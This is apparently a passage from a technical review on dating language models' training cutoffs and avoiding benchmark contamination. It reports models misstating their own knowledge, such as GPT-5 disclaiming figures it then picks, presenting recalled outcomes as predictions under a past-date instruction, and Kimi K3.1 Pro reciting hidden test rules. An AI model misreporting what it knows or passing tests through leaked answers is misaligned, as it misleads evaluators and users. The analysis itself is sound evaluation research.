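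Anyone who repeats the test should use the API rather than Anthropic's chat apps, which give the model hidden instructions called a system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Opus 5's system prompt about Anthropic suspending access to two models on 12 June 2026 and restoring it on 1 July. According to the passage, Claude knows about these events only from that notice. A tester who asked about the suspension in the app could wrongly conclude that Opus 5 had learned about the summer of 2026 in training.

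### When a served model changes

A company can also change a model after release without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT switched to an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. Two testers who asked "GPT-5.6 Sol" the same questions that week could have been testing different models. OpenAI announced the update but didn't say in the announcement whether the new version was trained on newer text. Its API page lists the model's default snapshot as "gpt-5.6-sol", with no date that would reveal a change.

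Public training summaries may also lag behind a change. If a provider trains a model already on the market on more data, the European Commission expects an updated summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly change the summary's content. A model's training data could therefore cover several months that its current summary doesn't.

A date in the model's name helps, but it doesn't tell testers what changed. DeepSeek released the update DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October 2026. The company's training summary covers the base model and gives a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026. Li and colleagues found no stated overall cutoff for the update, but measured a boundary of June 2026. Testers would have to run the earlier version on the same questions to learn whether the update moved that boundary.

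Testers can look for unannounced changes by keeping a fixed set of questions about the months around the boundary and asking them again every few weeks. The useful numbers are b, the number of answers that changed from wrong to right, and c, the number that changed from right to wrong. If the model is the same, the two should be about equal. McNemar's test compares them:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose 30 of 200 answers changed from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. Then z is 18/√42 ≈ 2.8, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The tester should run the same check on questions about much older events. If those scores also rise, the model has probably become better at answering in general, or declines to answer less often. If only the scores for recent months rise, and the search logs are empty, the company has probably trained the model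 on newer text.

A model update during a test can also create a step in the results that is unrelated to where the training data end. Asking questions from all the months in random order spreads the update's effect across them.

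## Why the model's own account does not settle the date

The quickest way to date a model's knowledge is to ask the model. Pęzik and colleagues asked each of the 35 models in their study for its cutoff and listed the replies beside the declared and measured dates. Of the 23 models with a declared cutoff, six gave the declared month and 17 gave an earlier one.

| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Declared cutoff | Last measured step |
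|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | June 2024 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | October 2023 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 November 2023 | August 2024 | May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

The declared date for gpt-oss-120b comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Pęzik and colleagues list it as July 2024, a month too late. They also give one month for Grok 4's reply in their text and another in their table.

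The dates that models give don't reliably err on the early side either. Of the 34 models with a measured step, 20 gave a date before the last step, but nine gave a date after it. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date nine months later than its answers support.

A model's reply about its own cutoff can be unreliable. Three DeepSeek models all have measured boundaries in July 2024, but when they were asked for their cutoffs, the replies were September 2023 from DeepSeek-V3, October 2023 from V3.1 and July 2024 from R1.

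### Where the stated date comes from

Nothing in a model's pretraining text marks where the text ends. People write about a model after its release, so the articles about knowledge cutoffs in its training data are about older models. The model could estimate the date from the latest events it knows about, but recent events have few mentions in the data, so the estimate would tend to be too early.

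Some of the strangest replies probably come from training text about older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has a declared cutoff of September 2021, and both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 gave the same month. GPT-4o's declared cutoff is October 2023, and Grok 3, Amazon's Nova Pro, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 all gave that month. The web contains many ChatGPT conversations and articles that state these dates, so models from other companies could easily have picked them up. However, nobody seems to have traced a particular reply to its training text, and October 2023 may be roughly right for some of the models that gave it.

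Developers can also teach a date in post-training, with example conversations in which the assistant states its cutoff. If an older model wrote the examples, the new model may learn the older model's cutoff instead of its own. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-120b to be very conservative about what it claims to know, but they have no way to test this.

The third source is the prompt. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, which concerns GPT-4o mini, a reply on OpenAI's behalf says the company inserted a sentence stating the cutoff because, without it, the model lacks information about where its knowledge ends and makes more mistakes about the past year. When Pęzik and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for its cutoff, it answered October 2021. The inserted sentence gave October 2023, so it was probably missing from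 their prompt, and the wrong answer fits OpenAI's explanation.

GPT-5 seems to have taken the cutoff date it reports from its prompt. When Qian and colleagues asked for its cutoff, it answered October 2024. OpenAI's documentation gives 30 September 2024, but a hidden message that a developer found in GPT-5's prompts gave October.

An inserted date can also be wrong. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 gives June 2024 as its cutoff, cites its system prompt, and doesn't reliably state later facts. Another user got news up to June 2025 from the same model without web search. These are user reports, not a measurement, but they suggest that one line in a prompt can make a self-reported date a year too early.

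Anyone can check this line for many open models. Zahran and colleagues found a fixed cutoff date in the chat templates of all six models they tested. The template for Llama 3.1 8B gives December 2023, so the model's correct reply may only repeat the date in the template. The template for gpt-oss-20b gives June 2024. If the larger gpt-oss model's template has the same line, then either the software that served the model left the line out, or the model replied September 2021 despite it.

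The current date given in the prompt can also change a model's self-report. When Zahran and colleagues put a 1963 date in Llama 3.2 3B's prompt, one reply gave 1963 as the year the model's knowledge stopped.

A tester with an open model can edit the cutoff date stated in the prompt and ask the model for its cutoff again. If the answer changes to match the edit, it is not evidence about the training data.

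### When a refusal hides an answer

A model's belief about its cutoff also affects other tests, by changing which questions it answers. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, a declined question scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. If post-training taught a model to decline questions about events after March, its scores would fall after March even if it had learned about April and May.

Grok 4 declined to answer 6.5% of the questions about the period before its scores fell and 77.0% of those about the period after. Pęzik and colleagues think this shows that the model starts refusing at about the point where its training data really end. That is plausible, and the declared cutoff supports it, but the scores can't confirm it because a model gets zero whether it withholds an answer or doesn't have one.

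Zahran and colleagues found clear evidence that a refusal can hide an answer. When they told Llama 3.2 3B that the date was 25 February 1941, its accuracy on 96 multiple-choice questions fell by 18.8 percentage points. Only the date in the prompt had changed, so the model can't have lost any knowledge. When they scored the probability the model gave to each answer letter instead of its written replies, the fall was only 5.2 points. Deleting the knowledge cutoff line from the prompt reduced the original loss to 7.3 points.

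Such losses are unlikely in an ordinary test, since no date between 2024 and 2026 caused a significant fall in accuracy. The scoring method can still help date a model if its token probabilities are available. If the written answers stop in March but the probabilities favor the right options through May, the model has learned about April and May but does not give answers about them.

Forced choice greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about 2026, and it serves a similar purpose for closed models. But we can't tell from a higher score whether the date would change too.

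### Asking for an answer and a claim together

Qian and colleagues tested this with FinDendro's economic and financial facts. They first asked the model for the value alone, with four options. A separate prompt listed each of the four values twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a best guess with the statement "I do not know this value", and the model picked one of the eight options. The researchers could then compare whether the model claimed to know a fact with whether it chose the right value in the first prompt.

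On the 1,340 facts left after the controls for easy guessing, GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only about 45%, a figure calculated from the published breakdown. It claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts, so comparing that figure with the 76% slightly overstates the difference.

GPT-5 was correct on 95% of the values it labeled as known and on 61% of those it labeled as unknown, compared with about 27% for blind guessing.

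The difference is larger if we leave out facts from after the model's measured boundary, the third quarter of 2024. Up to then, GPT-5 disclaimed 46% of the facts and was right on 75% of those. After the boundary it disclaimed every fact and was right on 33%. If 33% is what it can achieve by guessing, the share of the earlier disclaimed facts that it really knew is about

(0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 63%

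These figures also let us compare the two ways of scoring. Suppose that every "I do not know" counts as a wrong answer:

| GPT-5's score on the controlled facts | Up to the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.54 × 95% + 0.46 × 75% ≈ 86% | 33% |
| "I do not know" counts as wrong | 0.54 × 95% ≈ 51% | 0% |

GPT-5's score is far lower when it may answer "I don't know", but the score falls by more than 50 points with or without that option. The model's claims to know also end in the same quarter as its knowledge. Including the option would therefore badly understate how much GPT-5 knows but hardly change the estimated date.

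GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then chose the correct $55.51 from a list of options. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough memory of the price may be enough to pick the right one. A person who remembered that Intel traded in the mid-fifties might also say "I don't know" and then guess correctly. Some of GPT-5's denials may therefore be fair statements about exact figures. But someone who needs questions the model has no information about still can't rely on these denials, because a rough memory of the outcome is information.

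The results by type of fact fit this reading. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible outcomes, the share that each of the four large models claimed to know was within 16 percentage points of the share it got right.

### Claims that continue after the knowledge ends

Other models err in the opposite direction. Qian and colleagues define the end of a model's claims as the last quarter in which it claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020. This gives four dates for each model:

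| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Declared cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None found |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama 3.3 70B's claims to know figures continued for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. It claimed to know 53% of economic figures and got 32% right. Two smaller models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, overclaimed more. Each claimed to know about 70% of the facts and was right on 36% to 37% of the controlled ones.

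Llama's claims to know a figure stopped at the first quarter of 2023, the same quarter in which its score on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions began to fall. This suggests that the model makes such claims when its training data included a lot about the period, whether or not it learned the figure. This is only one model, though, and the match could be chance.

The one-quarter gap for GPT-4o is uncertain because it depends on the thresholds used. When Qian and colleagues lowered both thresholds from one half to one third, the gap grew to six quarters, while Llama's stayed at six or seven.

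The wording of the question also changes how much a model claims to know. GPT-4o claimed to know 20% of the facts when the prompt asked it to "recall" a value and 33% when asked to "predict" the same value. The same change in wording raised Llama's figure from 48% to 63%. Changing a verb can't change what a model has learned, so at least one figure in each pair must be a wrong measure of its knowledge.

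### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

Researchers who want to test forecasting on past events often tell the model to ignore what happened later. Qian and colleagues tested a simple version of this instruction. For June 2023 inflation, their only change was to begin the prompt with "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date."

| Model | Claims to know, without and with the date | Accuracy, without and with the date |
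|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |

GPT-5 stopped claiming to know the outcomes but still chose them. In a sense it followed the instruction, since nobody on 31 May could have known the June figure, but it now presented remembered figures as predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know more with the date than without it, and nobody has explained why.

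A multiple-choice question gives a model little room to simulate ignorance, because it has to pick an answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities instead. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments on Metaculus. Of these, 201 were settled before the earliest of the models' stated cutoffs, and 276 after the latest. The models had to answer using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

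The score was the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both groups of questions.

The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. It removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because far more people write about an election than about a company's sales.

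Even the 48% may be an overestimate. If a model has learned that an event happened, it might assign the event a probability of 98% without the instruction and 75% with it. Its Brier score would rise from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which suggests less knowledge, even though the forecast still favors the outcome it learned.

The later questions don't seem to have been much harder in themselves. Human forecasters on Metaculus, scored on their predictions from each question's first two weeks, did almost equally well on both groups (0.232 and 0.243). But a model that really reasoned from January 2023 would have to look about two years ahead for the later questions and only months ahead for many of the earlier ones. Longer forecasts are usually worse, so even that model would show some gap.

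The dates when the scores change are better evidence. Under the instruction, GPT-5.1's Brier score jumped by about 0.13 at its stated cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's jumped by about 0.17 in January 2025. A longer forecast can't explain two sudden jumps at different dates, because it should make the scores worse gradually and at the same time for both models.

The stated cutoffs in this study come from an unofficial list, and some are probably later than the date when the models' useful knowledge ends. The study treats gpt-oss-120b as knowing everything up to June 2024, but the model's measured boundary for news is September 2023. The model may never have learned the outcomes of some "known" questions, which would make the leak look smaller than it is.

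Asking the models to write out their reasoning didn't solve the problem. For the models the study classes as reasoning models, 98.8% of the written explanations contained no reference to later events, yet the remaining gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. So a tester can't rule out a leak by reading the explanation. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence, because the study counts both gpt-oss models as non-reasoning models, although OpenAI trained them as reasoning models and describes them that way.

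Sometimes the leak is easy to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023 and told to use nothing from after 2022. It answered 100% and explained that the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary had already ratified. Both parliaments voted on Finland's membership in March 2023.

### A partial remedy

A better prompt can make models follow a past date more consistently. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the model write two short sentences before answering. One states the assumed cutoff and the restriction it imposes, and the other lists facts from before that cutoff that are relevant to the question, with their years.

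The hardest of their tests uses questions whose answer changed because of an unexpected event. Equatorial Guinea hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations after Morocco, the planned host, dropped out. A model that knows nothing of the change should answer Morocco. Each question has four options, and the table gives the share on which the model chose the answer that fits the assumed cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With the two recall sentences |
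|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The two sentences helped all three models. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, possibly because a longer explanation gives the model more chances to mention what really happened.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical wars, battles and other events had ever occurred, with an assumed cutoff between zero and nine years before each event. The average success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the right answer was "No" every time, so a prompt that made the model say "No" more often would have scored just as well. Adding events from before the assumed cutoff, where the right answer is "Yes", would fix this.

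Even with the best prompt, the models still gave the wrong answer on 30% to 41% of the questions about unexpected changes. A right answer doesn't show ignorance of later events, because a model can answer "Morocco" when it knows that Morocco was the original host and dropped out. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts can't guarantee true forgetting. The method is useful for getting answers that fit a past date, but it can't make a period safe for testing forecasts.

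### What self-reports are good for

A model's claims about what it knows are somewhat informative. To measure how informative, Qian and colleagues compared accuracy on facts a model claimed to know with accuracy on facts from the same period that it claimed not to know. If the periods differed, a model could seem to judge its own knowledge well just by claiming to know old facts, which it usually knows better, and not to know new ones.

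| Model | Right when it claims to know | Right when it disclaims | Difference within the same period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 34% | 39 points (32 to 45) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 29% | 28 points (20 to 34) |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 61% | 18 points (13 to 22) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 48% | 8 points (3 to 15) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 31% | 6 points (−1 to 14) |

GPT-5 is very probably right when it reports knowing one of these figures, and GPT-4o can usually do little more than guess when it reports not knowing one. Neither pattern holds for the other models, so before relying on a model's claims, a tester has to check them against its answers.

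The self-reported date can also help a tester decide where to begin when the developer has published no cutoff. The questions should cover dates well before and after it, because the model's answer can be off by years. One of Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies was September 2021, almost three years before its scores fell in June 2024.

Asking the model for its cutoff is also an easy way to check the test setup. If an API model's stated cutoff changes from one week to the next, the company has probably changed the model or its hidden prompt, and the tester should rerun some earlier questions before combining new results with old ones.

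## Choosing benchmark tasks the model has not seen

If a benchmark problem and its solution were in the training data, a good score may reflect memory rather than the ability to solve new problems. Benchmark builders usually guard against this by testing only on tasks published after the model's declared cutoff. This fails if the declared cutoff is earlier than the actual cutoff, if a new task repeats an old one, or if the developer trained the model on the task at a later stage.

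### Scores before and after the cutoff

Researchers used training cutoffs to detect contamination before they used them to avoid it. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Both models had a declared cutoff of September 2021, and 6,738 of the problems dated from before it and 1,378 from after. The researchers counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If a model had memorized solutions, it should do better on problems that appeared more often, but only on those from before the cutoff.

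GPT-4's results fit this prediction. At equal difficulty, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count raised its odds of passing a test by 4.5% for the earlier problems but did not raise them for the later ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 2.5% and 1.4%, which are too close to tell apart. The effect for GPT-4 was much larger on the mathematical puzzles of Project Euler, at 47.8%, but neither model solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles from after the cutoff, so the effect could not be compared before and after it.

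Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark that keeps growing, *LiveCodeBench*. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and dated each problem by its contest. Among the LeetCode problems, a DeepSeek model did much worse on those dated after August 2023, GPT-4o on those dated after October 2023 (its declared cutoff), and Codestral on those dated after January 2024. If the problems had simply become harder, all three models' scores should have dropped at the same date.

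To compare models fairly, Jain and colleagues used only the later problems. Of the 511 problems, 349 remained when they started from September 2023, and a fair comparison with GPT-4o had to start from November. They used a model's release date if its developer had not published a cutoff.

### Live benchmarks in 2026

A live benchmark stays ahead of new models' training data only while someone keeps adding tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, treats version 6 of LiveCodeBench as useful only for comparison with earlier work. A related benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, received new problems every quarter until its last public set, which covers July to September 2025. Anyone testing a model with a 2026 cutoff has to apply LiveCodeBench Pro's method to newer contests. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which test models on real software projects, still receive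 new tasks.

LiveBench covers mathematics, programming, reasoning and language. According to *Position* (2026), its maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so a full refresh takes about six months. That is slow compared with the pace of model releases. For example, Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a declared cutoff in May. At this rate, only about a third of the questions would have been newer than the cutoff at release.

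Even large live benchmarks leave few usable tasks. *CurveShift* (2026) took LiveCodeBench results for 66 models and kept a result only if the problem was newer than the model's release. About 15% of the results remained, covering 39 models.

The best-known fixed benchmark for software work is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. The top score had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it that February because every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so a model that passes them may have seen the expected solution. A very high score on flawed tasks is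 therefore a warning sign.

### How a newer task can still be familiar

The simplest failure is a wrong date, as with Claude Opus 5, whose developer kept collecting some training data after the declared cutoff.

A new task can also have an old answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) takes questions from dated entries about news events. One entry is from April 2026, but its question is which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Programming contests and exams have the same problem if their writers reuse old ideas, and a contest's date doesn't reveal the reuse.

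Training after pretraining can expose a model to tasks that didn't exist when pretraining ended. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on six complete benchmarks, mixed with ordinary examples. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar number of clean examples. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%. The exam took place about five months after Qwen2.5's release, so a tester who relied on the original model's cutoff would have assumed the model had not seen it.

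Released models show signs of this too. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 come with tests that the model doesn't see while it works. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

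Some of these rules may be good guesses, since textbooks give typical vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker with evidence that is harder to explain as guessing. They changed a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

### Choosing the test window

A safe test window begins after the last date on which any of the compared models could have learned about the tasks. The tester can find that date in five steps:

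1. Measure each model's boundary with material like the benchmark. For programming tasks, ask about recent contests, software releases and bug fixes rather than elections.
2. Use the end of the decline. At its midpoint, the model still knows about half of what it normally would.
3. Add a margin by using the late end of the boundary's uncertainty range.
4. Check the developer's documents for a later date, such as the end of data collection. If they give none, use the release date.
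5. Take the latest date among all the models, and test every model on the same tasks from after it.

A knowledge boundary measured on one subject can be months off for another. Jia argues that a split between seen and unseen material is valid only for the task used to measure the boundary.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of measured boundaries. A model may have seen a few hundred benchmark solutions from a given month even if it can answer almost no ordinary questions about that month. A measured boundary can therefore show that a test window starts too early, but it can't prove that the model hasn't seen the tasks in that window. Choosing tasks published after the model's release date gives better protection, provided the tester uses downloaded weights or a fixed version of an API model.

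Tasks also need to be dated carefully. Someone may report a software bug in March and publish the fix in June, and the benchmark may add the task in September. The safest date to use is the earliest one on which any useful part of the solution was public.

Here is an invented example. A benchmark added 40 tasks a month from January 2025 to November 2026, 920 in all, and a tester wants to compare three models:

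| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared cutoff | March 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| Midpoint of the decline | March 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| End of the decline | April 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Late end of its range | June 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| End of data collection | June 2025 | Not published | August 2026 |
| Release | September 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
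| First safe month | July 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Tasks left for this model alone | 680 | 280 | 120 |

Model B's developer doesn't say when data collection ended, so the model's release date serves as its cutoff. The comparison starts from Model C's date, which leaves only the 120 tasks from September to November.

The next table shows how much each precaution increases the margin of error. The figures are for two models that have similar overall scores but get different results on 20% of the tasks. The 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 1.96 × √(0.2/n), where n is the number of tasks.

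| Start of the window | Tasks left | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 920 | ±2.9 points |
| After model C's declared cutoff | 360 | ±4.6 points |
| After the midpoint of its decline | 320 | ±4.9 points |
| After the end of its decline | 240 | ±5.7 points |
| After the late end of the range | 160 | ±6.9 points |
| After the end of data collection | 120 | ±8.0 points |

With 120 tasks, the tester can't reliably distinguish two models whose scores are five points apart. Waiting three more months would double the number of tasks and reduce the margin of error to 5.7 points. The tester could also compare A and B separately on their 280 shared tasks. Giving each model its own window and comparing the scores would be a mistake, because model A would be tested on many tasks that model C was not.

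For GPT-6 Astra, data collection ran until 6 August 2026, after the measured boundary in June, so a cautious window starts in September.

### Facts that changed after the cutoff

Factual tests can check whether an answer is really new. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automatically searches for facts that changed after a model's cutoff, using Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended. For example, Lionel Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, with a start date of 15 July 2023.

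The software checks that the new value differs from the old one, which excludes a player who left a club and came back. It then finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, confirms that the introduction names both Messi and the new team, and writes a question. The process is automatic, so updating the benchmark takes little work. People who checked samples found about 97% of the answers correct.

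AntiLeakBench gives the model the Wikipedia article along with the question, so it tests reading rather than recall. In the multiple-choice version, one of the wrong options is the outdated answer. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that most did worse after their cutoffs. Over the tested periods, Mistral Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

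Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores on the older questions. But part of the drop on later questions may occur because the article contradicts the model's memory, which it doesn't do for questions from before the cutoff. The model sometimes follows its memory instead of the article, which could also explain the rise in outdated choices.

Wu and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is strictly free of contamination depends on the cutoff date they use. Some models' scores fell before their declared cutoff, and other models' training data may run past theirs. A fact's recorded start date can also be later than the first news of it. Messi announced his move to Miami in June 2023, more than a month before the start date in Wikidata.

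### Checking each question

Lai and Huang built FutureBench to study what models do when a supplied text contradicts their knowledge. They needed to find out what each model already knew, so they asked every model every question without the supplied text instead of relying on dates alone. They told each model to decline if it didn't know the answer, and marked a question as known for that model if it answered correctly.

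The results show that the date is a useful but imperfect guide. FutureBench has 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, all after the cutoffs that Lai and Huang used for the six models. The models still answered some of them:

| Model | Later questions answered correctly without any text |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8% |
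| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3% |

For o4-mini that is about 180 questions. A correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model trained on later news. One question is when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, which the company had announced years ahead. Another is how long the Boko Haram insurgency had lasted by April 2026, which takes only a starting year and a subtraction. These questions would still be poor choices for a test that assumes the model doesn't know the answer.

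The cutoff date is a worse guide to what a model knows than to what it doesn't know. On the questions about events before the model's cutoff, DeepSeek-V3 answered only 41% correctly without being given a text, and GPT-5.1 answered 78% correctly.

A tester can remove the questions whose answers each model already knows or, when comparing models, every question whose answer any of them knows. But FutureBench relies on one reply per question, and a model may decline a question it could have answered. Asking each question more than once and adding a multiple-choice version would catch more of these cases. Lai and Huang also recommend keeping an old set of questions to see how models change, and reporting results for new questions separately.

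The same check doesn't work for programming or mathematics, because a correct solution is the intended result. For these tasks, the tester has to look for details that a model could not have worked out, such as the hidden rules in Terminal-Bench.

### Does a drop prove contamination?

A model that solves 60% of the tasks from before its cutoff and 45% of those from after it may have memorized some of the older ones. The newer tasks may also be harder, or use software that the model knows less well. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that scores alone can't separate these explanations. The score on older tasks is

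observed score = honest score + gain from contamination

and only the sum is known. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, the gain would be 15 points. If the older ones were easier by 15 points, it would be zero. If they were harder, it would be more than 15, and nothing in the scores rules out any value up to the full 60. The converse also holds, so a model whose score doesn't drop may still have memorized tasks. Zhang and Stadie work mainly on forecasting tests, but the proof applies to any score with a fixed range.

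As with dated questions, a control model shows how much harder the tasks became. If the control's score falls from 40% to 31% over the same period, difficulty probably explains 9 points of the tested model's 15-point drop, and the other 6 remain as evidence of contamination. This works only if harder tasks would lower both models' scores by the same amount. A control that solves 3% of the older tasks can lose at most 3 points, so at least 12 of the 15 points would count as contamination even if difficulty caused the whole drop.

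*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks in four languages. On tasks from after the model's cutoff, its success rate dropped by 19.2 points in Java, to 32.8%, and by 14.2 points in Scala, to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell it was low throughout and hardly changed. The paper suggests contamination as the explanation, since the training data probably contain much less OCaml and Haskell. That may be right, but the pattern could look much the same if the later tasks were simply harder, because the low OCaml and Haskell scores had little room to fall.

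Zhang and Stadie also describe a test for a sudden drop in a model's scores at its training cutoff. Without memorization, scores should change smoothly with task date, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model memorized solutions to earlier tasks. The test requires an accurate cutoff date and many tasks on both sides of it. Because training data often thin out gradually, the drop may be small even if the model memorized many earlier tasks.

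### Rewriting the tasks

Another control is to reword the tasks without changing their solutions. The drop in scores from older to newer tasks should shrink if the model recognizes the older tasks by their wording, and remain if the newer tasks are harder.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini to rewrite the 400 problems in LiveCodeBench's first version without changing which algorithms solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the original problems but not on the rewritten ones. The results were less clear for questions based on Wikipedia's lists of current events, where GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points and GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 to a gain of 2.8.

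The type of question also affected results on mathematics and physics papers. When o4-mini wrote multi-step problems from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. Most scores fell on the later papers when the questions asked models to fill in words missing from the abstracts. Three models answered fill-in questions from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, and their scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

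A test on OLMo 2, whose training data are public, helps explain this. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers that were certainly in the data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents most affected the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the missing-word questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten problems. So a model can be trained on a paper without gaining much on problems derived from it, and the lack of a drop is weak evidence of what was in the training data.

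Rewriting can change how hard a task is, so this control needs a baseline too. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared original and reworded questions from four older benchmarks. On one of them, HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, because the rewording had made the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a clean model's gap. After this correction, models deliberately trained on the test questions still scored 18.7 points higher on the originals, while models trained only on the legitimate practice questions showed no gap.

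*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares model scores on 89 software tasks with scores on modified versions that have different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have relied on familiarity with the originals, but the modified tasks may also be harder regardless of familiarity, and there is no baseline to separate the two effects.

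Rewording benchmark questions also fails if the model has seen the reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng's method missed models trained on the paraphrases. Comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on entirely new questions of the same kind detected those models, showing a gap of 33.4 points.

### When contamination changes a ranking

Contamination that raises every model's score equally does not change their ranking. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions and again by their scores on the reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. But a model deliberately trained on the GSM8K mathematics test fell 17 places on the reworded questions, so comparing rankings can detect serious contamination.

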